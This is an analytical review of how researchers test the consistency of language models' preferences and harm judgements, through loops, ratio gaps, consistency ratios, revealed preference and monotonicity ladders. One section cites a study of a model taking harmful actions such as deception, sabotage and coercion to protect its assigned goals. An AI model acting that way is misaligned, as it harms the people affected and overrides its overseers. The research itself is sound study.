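Blumer and colleagues point out that a model asked which item it would put first tends to pick the one that comes first on the number line or in the alphabet. Sorting items this way produces no loops, so the 0.2% is not evidence that the model had unusually firm preferences among numbers. Someone who chose the wording with the best consistency score would be measuring sorting instead of preferences.

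The one third is ambiguous too, because the count includes both orders of each pair. A model that always picks the first option contradicts itself on every pair when the options swap places, which gives a share of 50%. If position alone decided two thirds of the pairs and the rest fitted a single ranking perfectly, the share would be one third, even though the choices that the model makes the same way in both orders would contain no loop.

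Blumer and colleagues also computed this share for 50 sets of random choices, and every wording had a lower share than these. The comparison is needed because the random share, like the random ζ, depends on the number of outcomes. With three outcomes, random choices form a loop a quarter of the time, and reversing one of the three choices removes it, so the average share is 8%. The average approaches 50% as the number of outcomes grows.

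### Separating loops from noise

Beating random answers is a low bar. A model can also have one clear order and still produce loops, because its answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose each choice goes against the true order with probability ε, independently of the others. Three outcomes form a loop if the choice between the best and the worst is the only wrong one, or if it is the only right one. The probability of a loop is therefore

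ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε).

ε can be estimated without an answer key by swapping the order of the options. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, asks about each pair once in each order. The two answers conflict when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε), twice the probability of a circular triad. So if a model gives conflicting answers on 18% of pairs, ε is 10%, and noise alone should make 9% of triads circular. A rate well above 9% would need another explanation.

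This rule errs in the model's favour because it assumes that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. Models make more mistakes on close pairs, which produces fewer loops for the same number of conflicts. Position bias has a similar effect because it adds more conflicts than loops. A loop rate above the limit is therefore good evidence of a real contradiction, but a rate below it does not rule one out.

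Li instead estimates ε from how far each text's total of wins and losses departs from the totals a perfect ranking would give. He also allows separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second. In tests of six models on five kinds of text, the two rates were similar. But the method assumes a true order exists, so it would treat a stable loop as a set of errors.

In the study of homelessness and emergency care, an error rate of 2% to 6% per choice would be enough to explain every loop. The researchers asked about each sampled pair once per run, with the two cases in random order, so the loop counts alone are not enough to tell whether the models had circular preferences or a consistent ranking with occasional errors.

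Chawla and colleagues, who found loops that a single noisy scale could not explain, used a more flexible check. They ordered the outcomes by average win rate and estimated how the win rate for a pair depends on the gap between the two averages, without assuming the Bradley-Terry curve or any other. They then simulated answers from that relationship to measure how large the apparent contradictions would be from chance alone. The check requires several answers per pair, so it doesn't work for studies that collect only one.

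### Gaps between ratios

Ratio judgements need measures of their own, because they can conflict without forming a loop. The opening example did so, with answers of 4 for wetland against clinic, 3 for clinic against theatre and 5 for wetland against theatre. The gap between the implied and the direct ratio is easiest to handle as a logarithm:

g = ln(r_AB × r_BC / r_AC),

where r_AB is how many times as bad A is as B. For 4, 3 and 5, g is ln(12/5) = 0.88. The logarithm gives an implied ratio that is 2.4 times too high the same size of gap as one that is 2.4 times too low. With more outcomes, one can average the sizes of the gaps over all triads and convert the result back into a typical factor. The researcher who answered 33 where his other ratios implied 400 had a gap of 2.5, almost three times as large as the model's.

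Cautious answers, with ratios close to 1, keep the gap small. A model that answers 2 to all three questions has a gap of ln(4/2) = 0.69, and one that answers 10 to all three has a gap of ln(100/10) = 2.3, though both give the same answer every time regardless of how the ratios should fit together. A fair baseline is the gap after shuffling the model's own answers among the pairs, which keeps the sizes of the answers and removes only the connection between them. If the real gap is no smaller than the shuffled one, the ratios give no evidence of a common scale.

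Noise also affects these gaps. Suppose that when someone repeats a question, the model's answers typically vary by a factor of 1.3. Each gap combines three answers, so chance alone would produce a typical gap of √3 × ln(1.3) = 0.45, or a factor of about 1.6. The gap of ln(2.4) = 0.88 is then a little less than two standard deviations from zero, which is weak evidence of a contradiction. If 4, 3 and 5 were each the average of ten answers (on the logarithmic scale), the same gap would be about six standard deviations from zero.

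### The consistency ratio

The best-known test for ratio judgements comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for weighing criteria in a decision. Several recent systems have language models supply the ratios. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies the method to legal questions such as which trademark category "Salt" belongs to.

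The method starts with a table that gives how many times as bad the row's loss is as the column's:

| | Wetland | Clinic | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Clinic | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |
| Theatre | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The aim is to find one weight per loss. If the ratios multiplied correctly, multiplying each entry in a row by the weight of its column and adding up the results would give exactly n times the row's own weight, here 3 times. When the ratios conflict, the best available weights give a larger multiple, called the largest eigenvalue and written λ. The consistency index and the consistency ratio are then

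CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1) and CR = CI/RI,

where RI, the random index, is the average CI of tables that researchers have filled with random ratios. By convention a table passes if CR is 0.10 or less, meaning that it is at most a tenth as inconsistent as a random one.

With three outcomes, λ = 1 + c^(1/3) + c^(−1/3), where c is the factor by which the implied and direct ratios differ. For c = 2.4, λ is 3.09 and CI is 0.043. Published values of the random index for three items lie between about 0.52 and 0.58, so CR is 0.07 to 0.08 and the table passes. It would still pass if c were 2.6. Passing the test doesn't help a council decide on a flood scheme that is worthwhile at 12 theatres but not at 5.

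The weights also make the contradiction less visible. A common way to calculate them is to take the geometric mean of each row (for the wetland, the cube root of 1 × 4 × 5), which gives the wetland 67% of the total, the clinic 23% and the theatre 10%. These weights imply ratios of 2.99, 2.24 and 6.69 instead of 4, 3 and 5, so each answer has moved by a factor of 1.34, the cube root of 2.4. If only one answer was wrong, by a factor of 2.4, the method corrects part of that error but makes the other two answers wrong by a factor of 1.34.

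The usual scale also inflates the measured inconsistency because it stops at 9. If a model rates one harm as 4 times as serious as a second, and the second as 3 times as serious as a third, it would have to rate the first as 12 times as serious as the third to be consistent. The scale doesn't allow that answer, so some of the measured inconsistency comes from the scale rather than the model.

*Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the threshold should not be based on random tables, because people choose their ratios deliberately. It proposes checking whether the preferences implied by the whole table reverse when only three items are considered at a time. This check would catch contradictions that change the order of the items, but not the one in the example, where only the amounts conflict.

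Language models often fail even the lenient test. *CritLens* (2026) had a model produce 117 tables of ratios for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 57% passed, and the average CR was 0.105, with a maximum of 0.404. The system then adjusted the ratios, keeping them as close to the originals as it could. After that, every table passed and the average CR fell to 0.007.

The second result reflects the repair rather than the model's judgement. Similarly, *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) computes its ratios from measured distances between sets of data, which makes them consistent by design. A good consistency ratio is evidence that a model's judgements are consistent only if the model gave the ratios itself and nobody corrected them.

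### When scores and choices disagree

A model can also rate one outcome above another and then choose the lower-rated one when it compares them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when models judge chatbot replies. Each judge scored replies from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. A pair counts as a conflict if the reply with the higher score does not win, or if the scores are equal but the comparison is not a tie. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs that conflict.

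They also counted violations of transitivity within the comparisons. These include loops, as well as cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. The table gives the results before and after the researchers changed how they read the judges' answers.

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Sets of four with a violation | Sets of five with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
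| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Some score conflicts are unavoidable on a five-point scale. If a judge gives two good replies a 4 but slightly prefers one, the pair counts as a conflict, even though the scale is too coarse to show the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Conflicts fell, but GPT-4o's scores still disagreed with its comparisons for more than a fifth of pairs.

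For comparison, a judge that picked scores and winners at random, using all five scores equally often, would have a conflict ratio of at least 60%. The judges in the table have much lower ratios, but a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason reached 59%, about twice the ratio of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge.

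A violation rate can be interpreted only with the size of the set. The figures for sets of four and five replies describe the same comparisons, but a set of four contains 4 triads and a set of five contains 10, so the larger set has more chances to include a violation. If 3% of triads broke the rule independently, 11% of the sets of four and 26% of the sets of five would contain a violation, close to GPT-4o's 11.7% and 24.3%.

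Most of the violations involved ties, and not all of these are mistakes. A judge can detect no difference between replies A and B, or between B and C, yet detect one between A and C because the two small differences add up. The procedure also records a tie whenever the judge changes its answer after the replies swap places, so position bias also affects the count. The researchers add up the probabilities from both orders and take the most likely result, which breaks most ties. The large improvement in the table therefore comes mainly from measuring the same judge's output more finely. Forced choices avoid the problem by not allowing ties, but they make the model pick even when it may detect no difference.

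### Choices under a budget

Economists have a test for whether someone's choices among bundles of goods are consistent. If someone buys one bundle when another was affordable, they have revealed a preference for the first. They contradict themselves if they later buy the second when the first would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Choices satisfy it exactly when some stable scale of value could explain them all.

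For example, suppose a council has 12 units to spend on wetlands and clinics. When a wetland costs 2 and a clinic costs 1, the council buys 5 wetlands and 2 clinics. When the prices swap, it buys 2 wetlands and 5 clinics. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 9, so the two purchases reveal contradictory preferences. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. The budget has to fall from 12 to 9, so the index is 9/12 = 0.75, where 1 would mean no contradiction.

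Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the test to moral questions. In October 2024 he asked 39 models to rate, from 0 to 5, how far they agreed with five statements. One was that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people in order to save many. The models first answered freely. In 160 further rounds they had to pick from a list of up to 100 combinations of answers that all satisfied an equation like the council's budget. The "prices" were rates of exchange between answers, so moving one answer by one point could use up as much of the budget as moving another by two.

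To set a baseline, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists for each model. Seven of the 39 models had an index higher than at least 95% of their random sets, among them versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. About two would do so by luck if all 39 chose at random, so the group as a whole shows some consistency, but one or two of the seven may have just been lucky. Some of the other models had picked "Option 1" every time, which amounts to choosing at random because the lists were in random order.

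Passing meant only that a model did better than chance. One of the seven had an index of 0.33, so its budgets would have to shrink by two thirds before its contradictions disappeared. Seror warns that the low scores probably understate the models' consistency, since the combination a model would have chosen was often missing from the list. The random choices came from the same lists, so the comparison with chance is still fair, but the index itself is hard to interpret.

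The test also depends on budgets that cross, so that each round allows some bundles the other doesn't. If wetlands and clinics had been so cheap in one round that the council could never have afforded the same bundle in the other, its choices could not have contradicted each other, and even random choices would have scored 1. Seror chose prices that made the budgets cross often, which gave the models many chances to contradict themselves.

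## Comparing different kinds of harm directly

No published benchmark appears to test how many times worse language models judge an environmental loss to be than a social or cultural one, and whether those ratios multiply correctly. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether models can compare the loss of a wetland, a clinic and a theatre on one scale. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* has about 800 metrics, but they describe how AI affects people rather than how models compare harms.

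*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest match in subject. It covers material payoffs, inequality and the environment, but not culture. It defines an environmental exchange rate as the number of material tokens that one environmental unit is worth to the model, and it defines a similar rate for reducing inequality. The method describes a model by a single pair of these rates, so it assumes a common scale instead of testing for one.

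Other recent studies have models compare medical mistakes with legal ones, blackmail with sabotage, or years of life with income. They were designed to answer other questions, but they give some idea of what a direct test would find.

### Picking the most and least harmful error

A wrong drug dose usually matters more than a slip in a practice algebra problem, yet most benchmarks count each as one error. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *UtilityBench* to give each error its own penalty. It has 15,000 questions from fields such as medicine, law, finance and programming. Half have an answer that can be checked. The other half lack information or rest on a false premise, so a model should decline to answer them.

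The estimates of how much harm a wrong answer would do come from best-worst scaling. A judge looks at four questions and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. These two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving open only the order of the middle two. Every judge imagines the same situation, in which an ordinary adult relies on a definite but wrong answer.

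The judges were language models. DeepSeek V4 Pro first sorted the questions roughly into high, medium and low consequence, and a second model reviewed the uncertain cases. The researchers used these groups only to decide which questions to put together. They made 18,750 sets of four questions. Of these, 45% drew on one group, 35% combined questions from different groups and 20% were random. Two of three cheaper models judged each set, and the third joined if they disagreed. If there was still no majority, two models from a more expensive pool, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, also judged the set.

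Having judges pick the most and least harmful error in each set of four is an efficient way to build a scale but a poor way to find contradictions. The picks within one set can't form a loop, because they only place one error at the top and one at the bottom. A loop would have to run across several sets, and the sets cover less than 0.1% of the 112 million possible pairs, so few circular triads could show up, whatever the judges' preferences were.

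### Turning the picks into costs

A Bradley-Terry fit gives each question i a score η_i, the logarithm of its strength. Lei and colleagues turn the score into a cost:

L_i = 2 exp(η_i − median η).

The median question has a penalty of 2, so a wrong answer subtracts twice as much as a correct answer adds. The researchers chose 2 because studies of choices about money often find that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The penalties average 5.1 and range from 0.07 to 104.7, so the largest is about 1,480 times the smallest.

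That factor, though, comes from the odds of the judges' choices, not from amounts of harm. Lei and colleagues defend the formula by saying that it preserves the fitted ratios and broadly agrees with research on how people perceive magnitudes. But if a less consistent panel produced the same order with half the difference between scores, the formula's values would span a factor of 38 instead of 1,480, even though the errors would be just as harmful.

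This would change what a model ought to do. The benchmark charges 2 for declining a question that has an answer, so a model should answer such a question only if its chance p of being right satisfies

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

At the highest cost, the model needs to be 97% sure to answer. Halving the differences between scores would lower the highest cost to 14.5 and the required confidence to 81%. A model that is 90% sure should therefore decline in the first case and answer in the second, even though the questions rank in the same order.

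The weight a judge gives an error combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Wrong dosing advice could kill a person, but only if someone follows it and no pharmacist catches the mistake. Two judges can therefore agree on how bad an overdose is and still weigh the error differently.

### How far people and models agree

To check the models' ranking, the researchers had 25 master's and doctoral students do the same task on 1,500 of the questions, with three students judging each set of four. The students' ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71. The correlation rose as the researchers included more judgements from either the students or the models, as one would expect if individual judgements vary around an order that people and models partly share.

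Some of this agreement could come from broad differences between types of question. Perhaps people and models both consider medical errors worse than trivia errors, and agree on little else. To test this, Lei and colleagues divided the questions into 38 groups, by source and by whether they had an answer, and shuffled the models' scores within each group 9,999 times. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so people and models must agree to some extent about which errors within a group are worse. The test doesn't show whether they agree more within groups than between them.

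A rank correlation can't validate the amounts either. It would be 0.71 whether the costs spanned a factor of 38 or 1,480.

Lei and colleagues suggest that models struggle to judge how serious an error would be when they see one question at a time. They told four models to consider the potential risk of a question before answering it, and scored the answers with a measure that penalizes each wrong answer according to how serious it is. Compared with a simple hint about refusing, this instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score and lowered the other three models' scores. Another possible explanation is that the models misjudged how likely they were to be right.

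### Trading years of life against income

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on amounts. It compares GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans. The researchers showed both the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They randomly varied features such as age at death, household income and hardship at work, so they could use the choices to estimate how much income makes up for a lost year of life or a stressful job.

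The model's valuations of longevity and hardship, the only two attributes with estimates precise enough to compare, were within 50% of people's. The model's choices also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is a weak test, because two people who saw the same pair agreed only about 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22).

A model can roughly match the average American's rate of exchange between very different goods, such as income and longevity, but this doesn't show that the model applies that rate consistently. The estimates pool choices across 21,270 distinct scenarios, so they give one average rate even if the model's rate changes from one scenario to the next.

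### A severity scale for 22 harms

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) needed a scale of severity for *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, a wider study of one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote descriptions of 18 harmful actions, three in each of six categories: leaking information, deception, impersonation, sabotage, coercion and withholding help. They added four outcomes as reference points: a ten-minute wait, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and a hundred deaths.

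The model compared all 231 pairs in five wordings and both orders. The researchers used the probability the model gave each answer, instead of sampling repeated answers, and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to these probabilities. The scale's ranking matched the model's choice in 98% of the pairs. When they held some comparisons out of the fit, the scale predicted which option the model favored in 96.0% of them. Leaving out any one wording, or reversing the options, hardly changed the ranking.

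Most of these pairs compare different kinds of harm (207 of the 231, if the reference outcomes count as a kind of their own). The fitted order gets only four or five of the 231 pairs wrong, so it is right on at least 202 of the 207. At least for this list, the model can rank deception, sabotage and coercion in a single order of severity.

However, the list makes the task easy. It runs from interrupting a test service for ten minutes to killing a hundred people, and the researchers deliberately wrote a mild, a moderate and a severe harm for each category. Pokharel and colleagues showed that widely spaced lists rarely produce loops, and the few mismatches in Jaipersaud and Creager's data were between harms close together on the scale. A council that has to choose between a wetland and a clinic faces a much closer comparison than most pairs on the list.

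Like other Bradley-Terry scales, this one can't show how many times worse one harm is than another, such as causing a hundred deaths compared with canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving one person to die.

### How a good order can come with bad ratios

Ratios between ratings change with how strict the rater is. If one rater gives two harms a 4 and a 2, and a more lenient rater gives them a 3 and a 1, the order is the same, but the ratio is 2 for the first rater and 3 for the second.

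Models differ a lot in how strict they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that the average marks of different model judges were spread over 15% to 33% of the available range. Two trained human markers differed by 1% or less on the same sets of essays. Rank correlations don't show these differences in strictness.

The steps of a rating scale can also be unreliable. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined how models used nine rating scales with labels such as Insult, Violence and Genocide. On a scale that works, the severity at which a 3 becomes more likely than a 2 is higher than the severity at which a 2 becomes more likely than a 1. On three of the scales, including Violence, these thresholds were in no general order. Yet the models agreed closely on Violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. So raters can agree on the numbers even when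 a higher number does not reliably mark a further step in severity.

Exchange rates are also fragile because they are ratios of weights, which can change a lot when a small denominator changes slightly. Suppose a model's choices imply weights of 0.60 on the environment, 0.30 on inequality and 0.10 on material payoffs. One environmental unit is then worth 0.60/0.10 = 6 material tokens. If the weights were 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 instead, it would be worth 13. The exchange rate more than doubles, even though the order of the three concerns is the same and no weight moves by more than 0.05. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* summarises its rates by their medians because they are skewed and have no upper limit, becoming infinite if a model gives material payoffs no weight.

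People have the same difficulty with amounts. In NunoSempere's experiment, one researcher judged the most valuable piece of research to be about 126,000 times as valuable as the least valuable. For another, who had taken particular care to be consistent, the ratio was about 4 trillion. Ratios can multiply correctly whether the range is wide or narrow, so the researchers could not tell from consistency alone which range was right.

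### Comparisons within one kind and across kinds

There is a simple reason to expect comparisons across kinds to be less steady. Suppose that a model's rating of a harm is its severity plus a tilt that is the same for all harms of that kind:

rating = severity + tilt.

The environmental tilt cancels when the model compares a wetland with a pond, but when it compares a wetland with a clinic, the difference between the environmental and social tilts remains. If mentioning nature in a question raises the environmental tilt, every comparison between an environmental and a social loss shifts, while comparisons among environmental losses stay the same.

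*StereoTales* (2026) found similar tilts when 23 models and a group of people rated how harmful various stereotypes were. Gemini and Gemma models gave lower ratings than people for nearly every type of stereotype, by as much as a point, while several OpenAI models were close to people or slightly above. After the researchers subtracted each rater's average to correct for overall harshness, nearly all the model families rated stereotypes about social class and ideology as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful.

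A model with such a tilt could rank gender stereotypes exactly as people do and still disagree with them about whether a gender stereotype is worse than one about class. If the tilt stays the same from one question to the next, the model has different values from people but doesn't contradict itself, though the ratings don't show whether the tilt stays the same.

Jaipersaud and Creager found little sign that Qwen gives any category of harm more or less weight than the severity of its harms would predict. They asked Qwen to choose between committing one of the 18 harms and losing one of 14 goals. Two scores from separate comparisons, one for the severity of the harm and one for the importance of the goal, explained 56% of the variation in held-out choices. Adding an effect for each category of harm raised this only to 59%, whereas adding an effect for every individual harm and goal raised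 it to 81%. Most of the variation that the scores missed therefore came from particular harms and goals rather than from categories of harm. But the six categories are all forms of misconduct and may be more alike than a wetland and a clinic.

Models are also not always consistent when they compare harms of the same kind. Jiang, Li and colleagues asked models to assess one kind of harm, the social impact of conspiracy theories. With plain prompts, the models had trouble with fine-grained comparisons, and their assessments depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

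How close two outcomes are in value may affect a model's consistency more than whether they are of the same kind. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models judged which of two texts would be easier for students, and position bias occurred mostly when the texts were close in difficulty. If a study compared similar wetlands with each other, but a large wetland with a small clinic, models might be more consistent across kinds only because those comparisons were easier. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make the pairs within a kind and the pairs across kinds equally close in value.

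A fair test could start with four losses, two environmental and two to the community. Suppose a model answers that losing a wetland is 6 times as bad as losing a pond, losing a clinic is 3 times as bad as losing a playground, and losing the wetland is 4 times as bad as losing the clinic. These answers imply that losing the pond is 4 × 3/6 = 2 times as bad as losing the playground. If the model answers 5 when asked to compare those two directly, its ratios conflict by a factor of 2.5.

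Researchers could repeat this with many sets of four and compare the gaps with those from sets that contain only one kind of loss. Larger gaps in the mixed sets would point to a problem in comparing the two kinds. A single consistency ratio for the whole table would hide this difference because it combines both sorts of gap. The test also needs at least two questions that compare one kind of loss with the other, because with only one, any answer would join two consistent sets of ratios into one consistent scale.

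## Testing whether more of a good or harm counts for more

Monotonicity is the requirement that more of what makes an outcome good should never make a model less likely to choose it. For example, a model that would rather restore a wetland than open a clinic should still choose the wetland if the restoration brings back more wildlife. In *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested 16 model configurations for monotonicity.

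A model's preferences form a loop if it prefers the improved outcome (A+) to the original (A), and A to the alternative (B), but B to A+. A test that uses a fixed list of outcomes can miss this loop because the list may not include A+.

### From an outcome to a ladder

Ajayi and her colleagues started with the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They removed those that can't vary in degree, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, and those that vary only in number, such as receiving $10 or $50. The test therefore covers differences in intensity or severity, not in quantities such as the number of birds saved or hectares restored.

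For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the property that made it better or worse. It then wrote three less desirable versions and three more desirable ones, which together with the original made a "ladder" of seven steps. The website for *Incoherent Values?* gives an example in which a person feels one of the following for ten minutes:

1. a faint flicker of contentment
2. slight pleasantness
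3. mild, low-key happiness
4. happiness (the original outcome)
5. notably strong happiness
6. happiness as intense as in the happiest moment of their life
7. happiness more intense than any they have felt before

For a harm such as debt, the ladder runs from the most severe version to the mildest, so step 7 is always the best. Human reviewers sent 35 ladders back for revision, for example because two properties changed at once. That left 146 ladders, and GPT-5.5 put each of them through three checks:

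- **Pairs:** GPT-5.5 compared every two steps in both orders, which took 42 questions per ladder. It had to choose the better step at least 95% of the time, and 123 ladders passed.
- **Property:** GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each step up changed only the intended property. The researchers kept 124 ladders.
- **Ranking:** GPT-5.5 saw all seven steps in shuffled order and had to rank them exactly as intended. It did so for 109 ladders.

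The three checks left 100 ladders, but the property check was lenient. A ladder failed it only if GPT-5.5 objected all ten times to each of at least four of the six steps up. Only 9 of the 146 ladders got a clean result on every step, while 115 were inconclusive and were kept. At least 91 of the final 100 were therefore inconclusive.

The model then compared each step with the same 30 alternatives from other categories of outcome, such as someone saving an alligator from death. It chose between each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. That makes 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 questions per ladder, or about 420,000 per model. No question compared two steps of the same ladder.

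### One dip fails the curve

For each ladder and alternative, the 20 answers at each step give a win rate, and the seven win rates form a curve. The curve is strictly monotone if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

where p₁ is how often the model chooses step 1 over the alternative, and so on. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two curves that differ only at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
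|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. A curve can have flat stretches and still pass, so if a model always saves the alligator, however happy the person would be, that curve passes with seven win rates of 0%. This is reasonable, since someone could consistently think that no ten minutes of happiness is worth an animal's life.

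The results for GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model from Z.ai, are harder to defend. The model chose the person's happiness over the alligator less often when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary (step 3 to step 4), and less often again when it increased from matching the best moment of the person's life to surpassing it (step 6 to step 7).

However, a dip creates a loop only if the win rate falls below 50%. If it falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both steps to the alternative, so all three outcomes fit one order. Smaller dips still break strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues used. Under this condition, a model that nearly always prefers step 5 to step 4 should choose step 5 over the alligator at least as often as it chooses step 4 over the alligator. But a single scale can produce such dips if some judgements are noisier than others, as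 in Thurstone's model.

### Results with reasoning off and on

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often switch this on or off. The table gives the share of strictly monotone curves with reasoning on and off, with a dash where the study has no result.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
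| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

The average is 59.5%. Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, where Nano, the smallest model, scored higher with reasoning on than the standard model did with it off. Reasoning changed the other models' scores much less, and it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by almost nine points. The evidence that reasoning matters more than size therefore comes only from one company's models.

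Even for those models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning setting, because the prompt changed too. Only the reasoning version included an instruction to take its time. The GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning were also limited to 150 or 200 output tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3,000 for the other models that reasoned. If that limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, it could have cut off longer replies before the final letter, and the researchers excluded replies without a readable answer.

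Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on life and species, but 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues link the low scores to disagreement in the training text about those subjects. But only four ladders cover life and species, three cover personal freedom and one covers religion, so a few oddly written steps could account for much of the difference.

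### Trends behind the dips

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test, a less strict measure that checks for an overall upward trend, found a significant one in 77.2% of curves. Another less strict measure fits the closest curve that never changes direction and reports how much of the variation it explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average was 0.932, but a steadily falling curve scores as high as a steadily rising one on this measure.

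On the same measures, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest share of monotone curves, 80.1%, but the lowest share with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have been monotone without a significant upward trend, probably because they were flat or nearly flat. Flat curves aren't contradictory, but they pass the monotonicity test easily. They occur when the alternative is so much better or worse than everything on the ladder that moving along it hardly affects the choice.

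Flat curves could also explain some of the gain from reasoning, because reasoning made upward trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models. They can't explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning on, 58.2% of Nano's curves passed and 23.2% had no significant trend, so at least 35% both passed and rose. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% did both. For Mini and the standard model, the same calculation doesn't rule out that flat curves explain the whole gain.

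Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the step number helps predict choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings between a step and an alternative, then used it to predict the model's choices in the rest. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.918. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, the average fell to 0.664, which is still above chance because some alternatives are easier to beat than others. The step number significantly improved the predictions in 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder.

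This shows that the models responded to the differences between steps, but there could still be dips. The formula assumes that each step up changes the odds by the same factor, so it can't represent a dip, and a curve that mostly rises would fit it well even with one in the middle.

GLM-4.5 Base, a text predictor without the later training that would make it an assistant, is the extreme case. The step number helped to predict its choices on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves were monotone. Most of the curves rose overall but dipped along the way, and 87.4% had a significant upward trend. The paper's appendix attributes the low score to strong trends in the wrong direction, which can't be right for most of the curves.

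### How a sensible model could fail

The strict test makes small faults look large, because a curve has six steps up and fails if the win rate dips at any of them. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at about one step in twelve. The same answers could then be described as failing on about four curves in ten or as going the right way at eleven steps in twelve, which sounds much better.

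Curves could also fail by chance. Suppose a model has no preference between the alternative and any of the seven steps, and picks between them at random. Its true win rates are all 50%, but the observed rates will vary by chance, and only about 0.2% of its curves will pass. A model that always picks the alternative will pass every time. The test therefore favours decisive models, whether or not they respond to the steps.

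Ajayi and colleagues, however, ran their trials at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer. Its ten answers to the same question in the same order will then be nearly identical, so the 20 answers behave more like two, one for each order. Coin-flip noise is therefore less of a worry. An undecided model that always answers "A" would score 50% at every step and pass.

A small change in wording can tip a close decision and flip all ten repeats in one order of the options, which lowers the win rate by 50 points. Such a drop looks like a firm reversal even when the model was almost undecided. Statistical tests that treat the 20 answers as independent, including the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, will therefore overstate how certain the trends are. The prediction test avoids this by shuffling whole pairs, with all the answers about each pair kept together.

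Another worry is that language models wrote and checked the ladders. These models included Opus 4.6, which was also tested, and GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company as three of the tested models. Twenty-nine of the ladders concern US politics and policies, where people disagree about which direction is better. If GPT-5.4 preferred a different order from the intended one, a dip would reflect that preference and not a contradiction.

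Direct comparisons mostly resolve this worry. When asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off agreed 99.0% of the time, and on 70 of the 100 ladders it agreed in every comparison, yet 58.7% of its curves failed. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders failed, more than a quarter of all its curves must have failed on ladders where it always agreed with the intended order. In those cases, it chose the better step over the worse one when it saw both, but was less likely to choose the better step than the worse one when each was paired with the same alternative.

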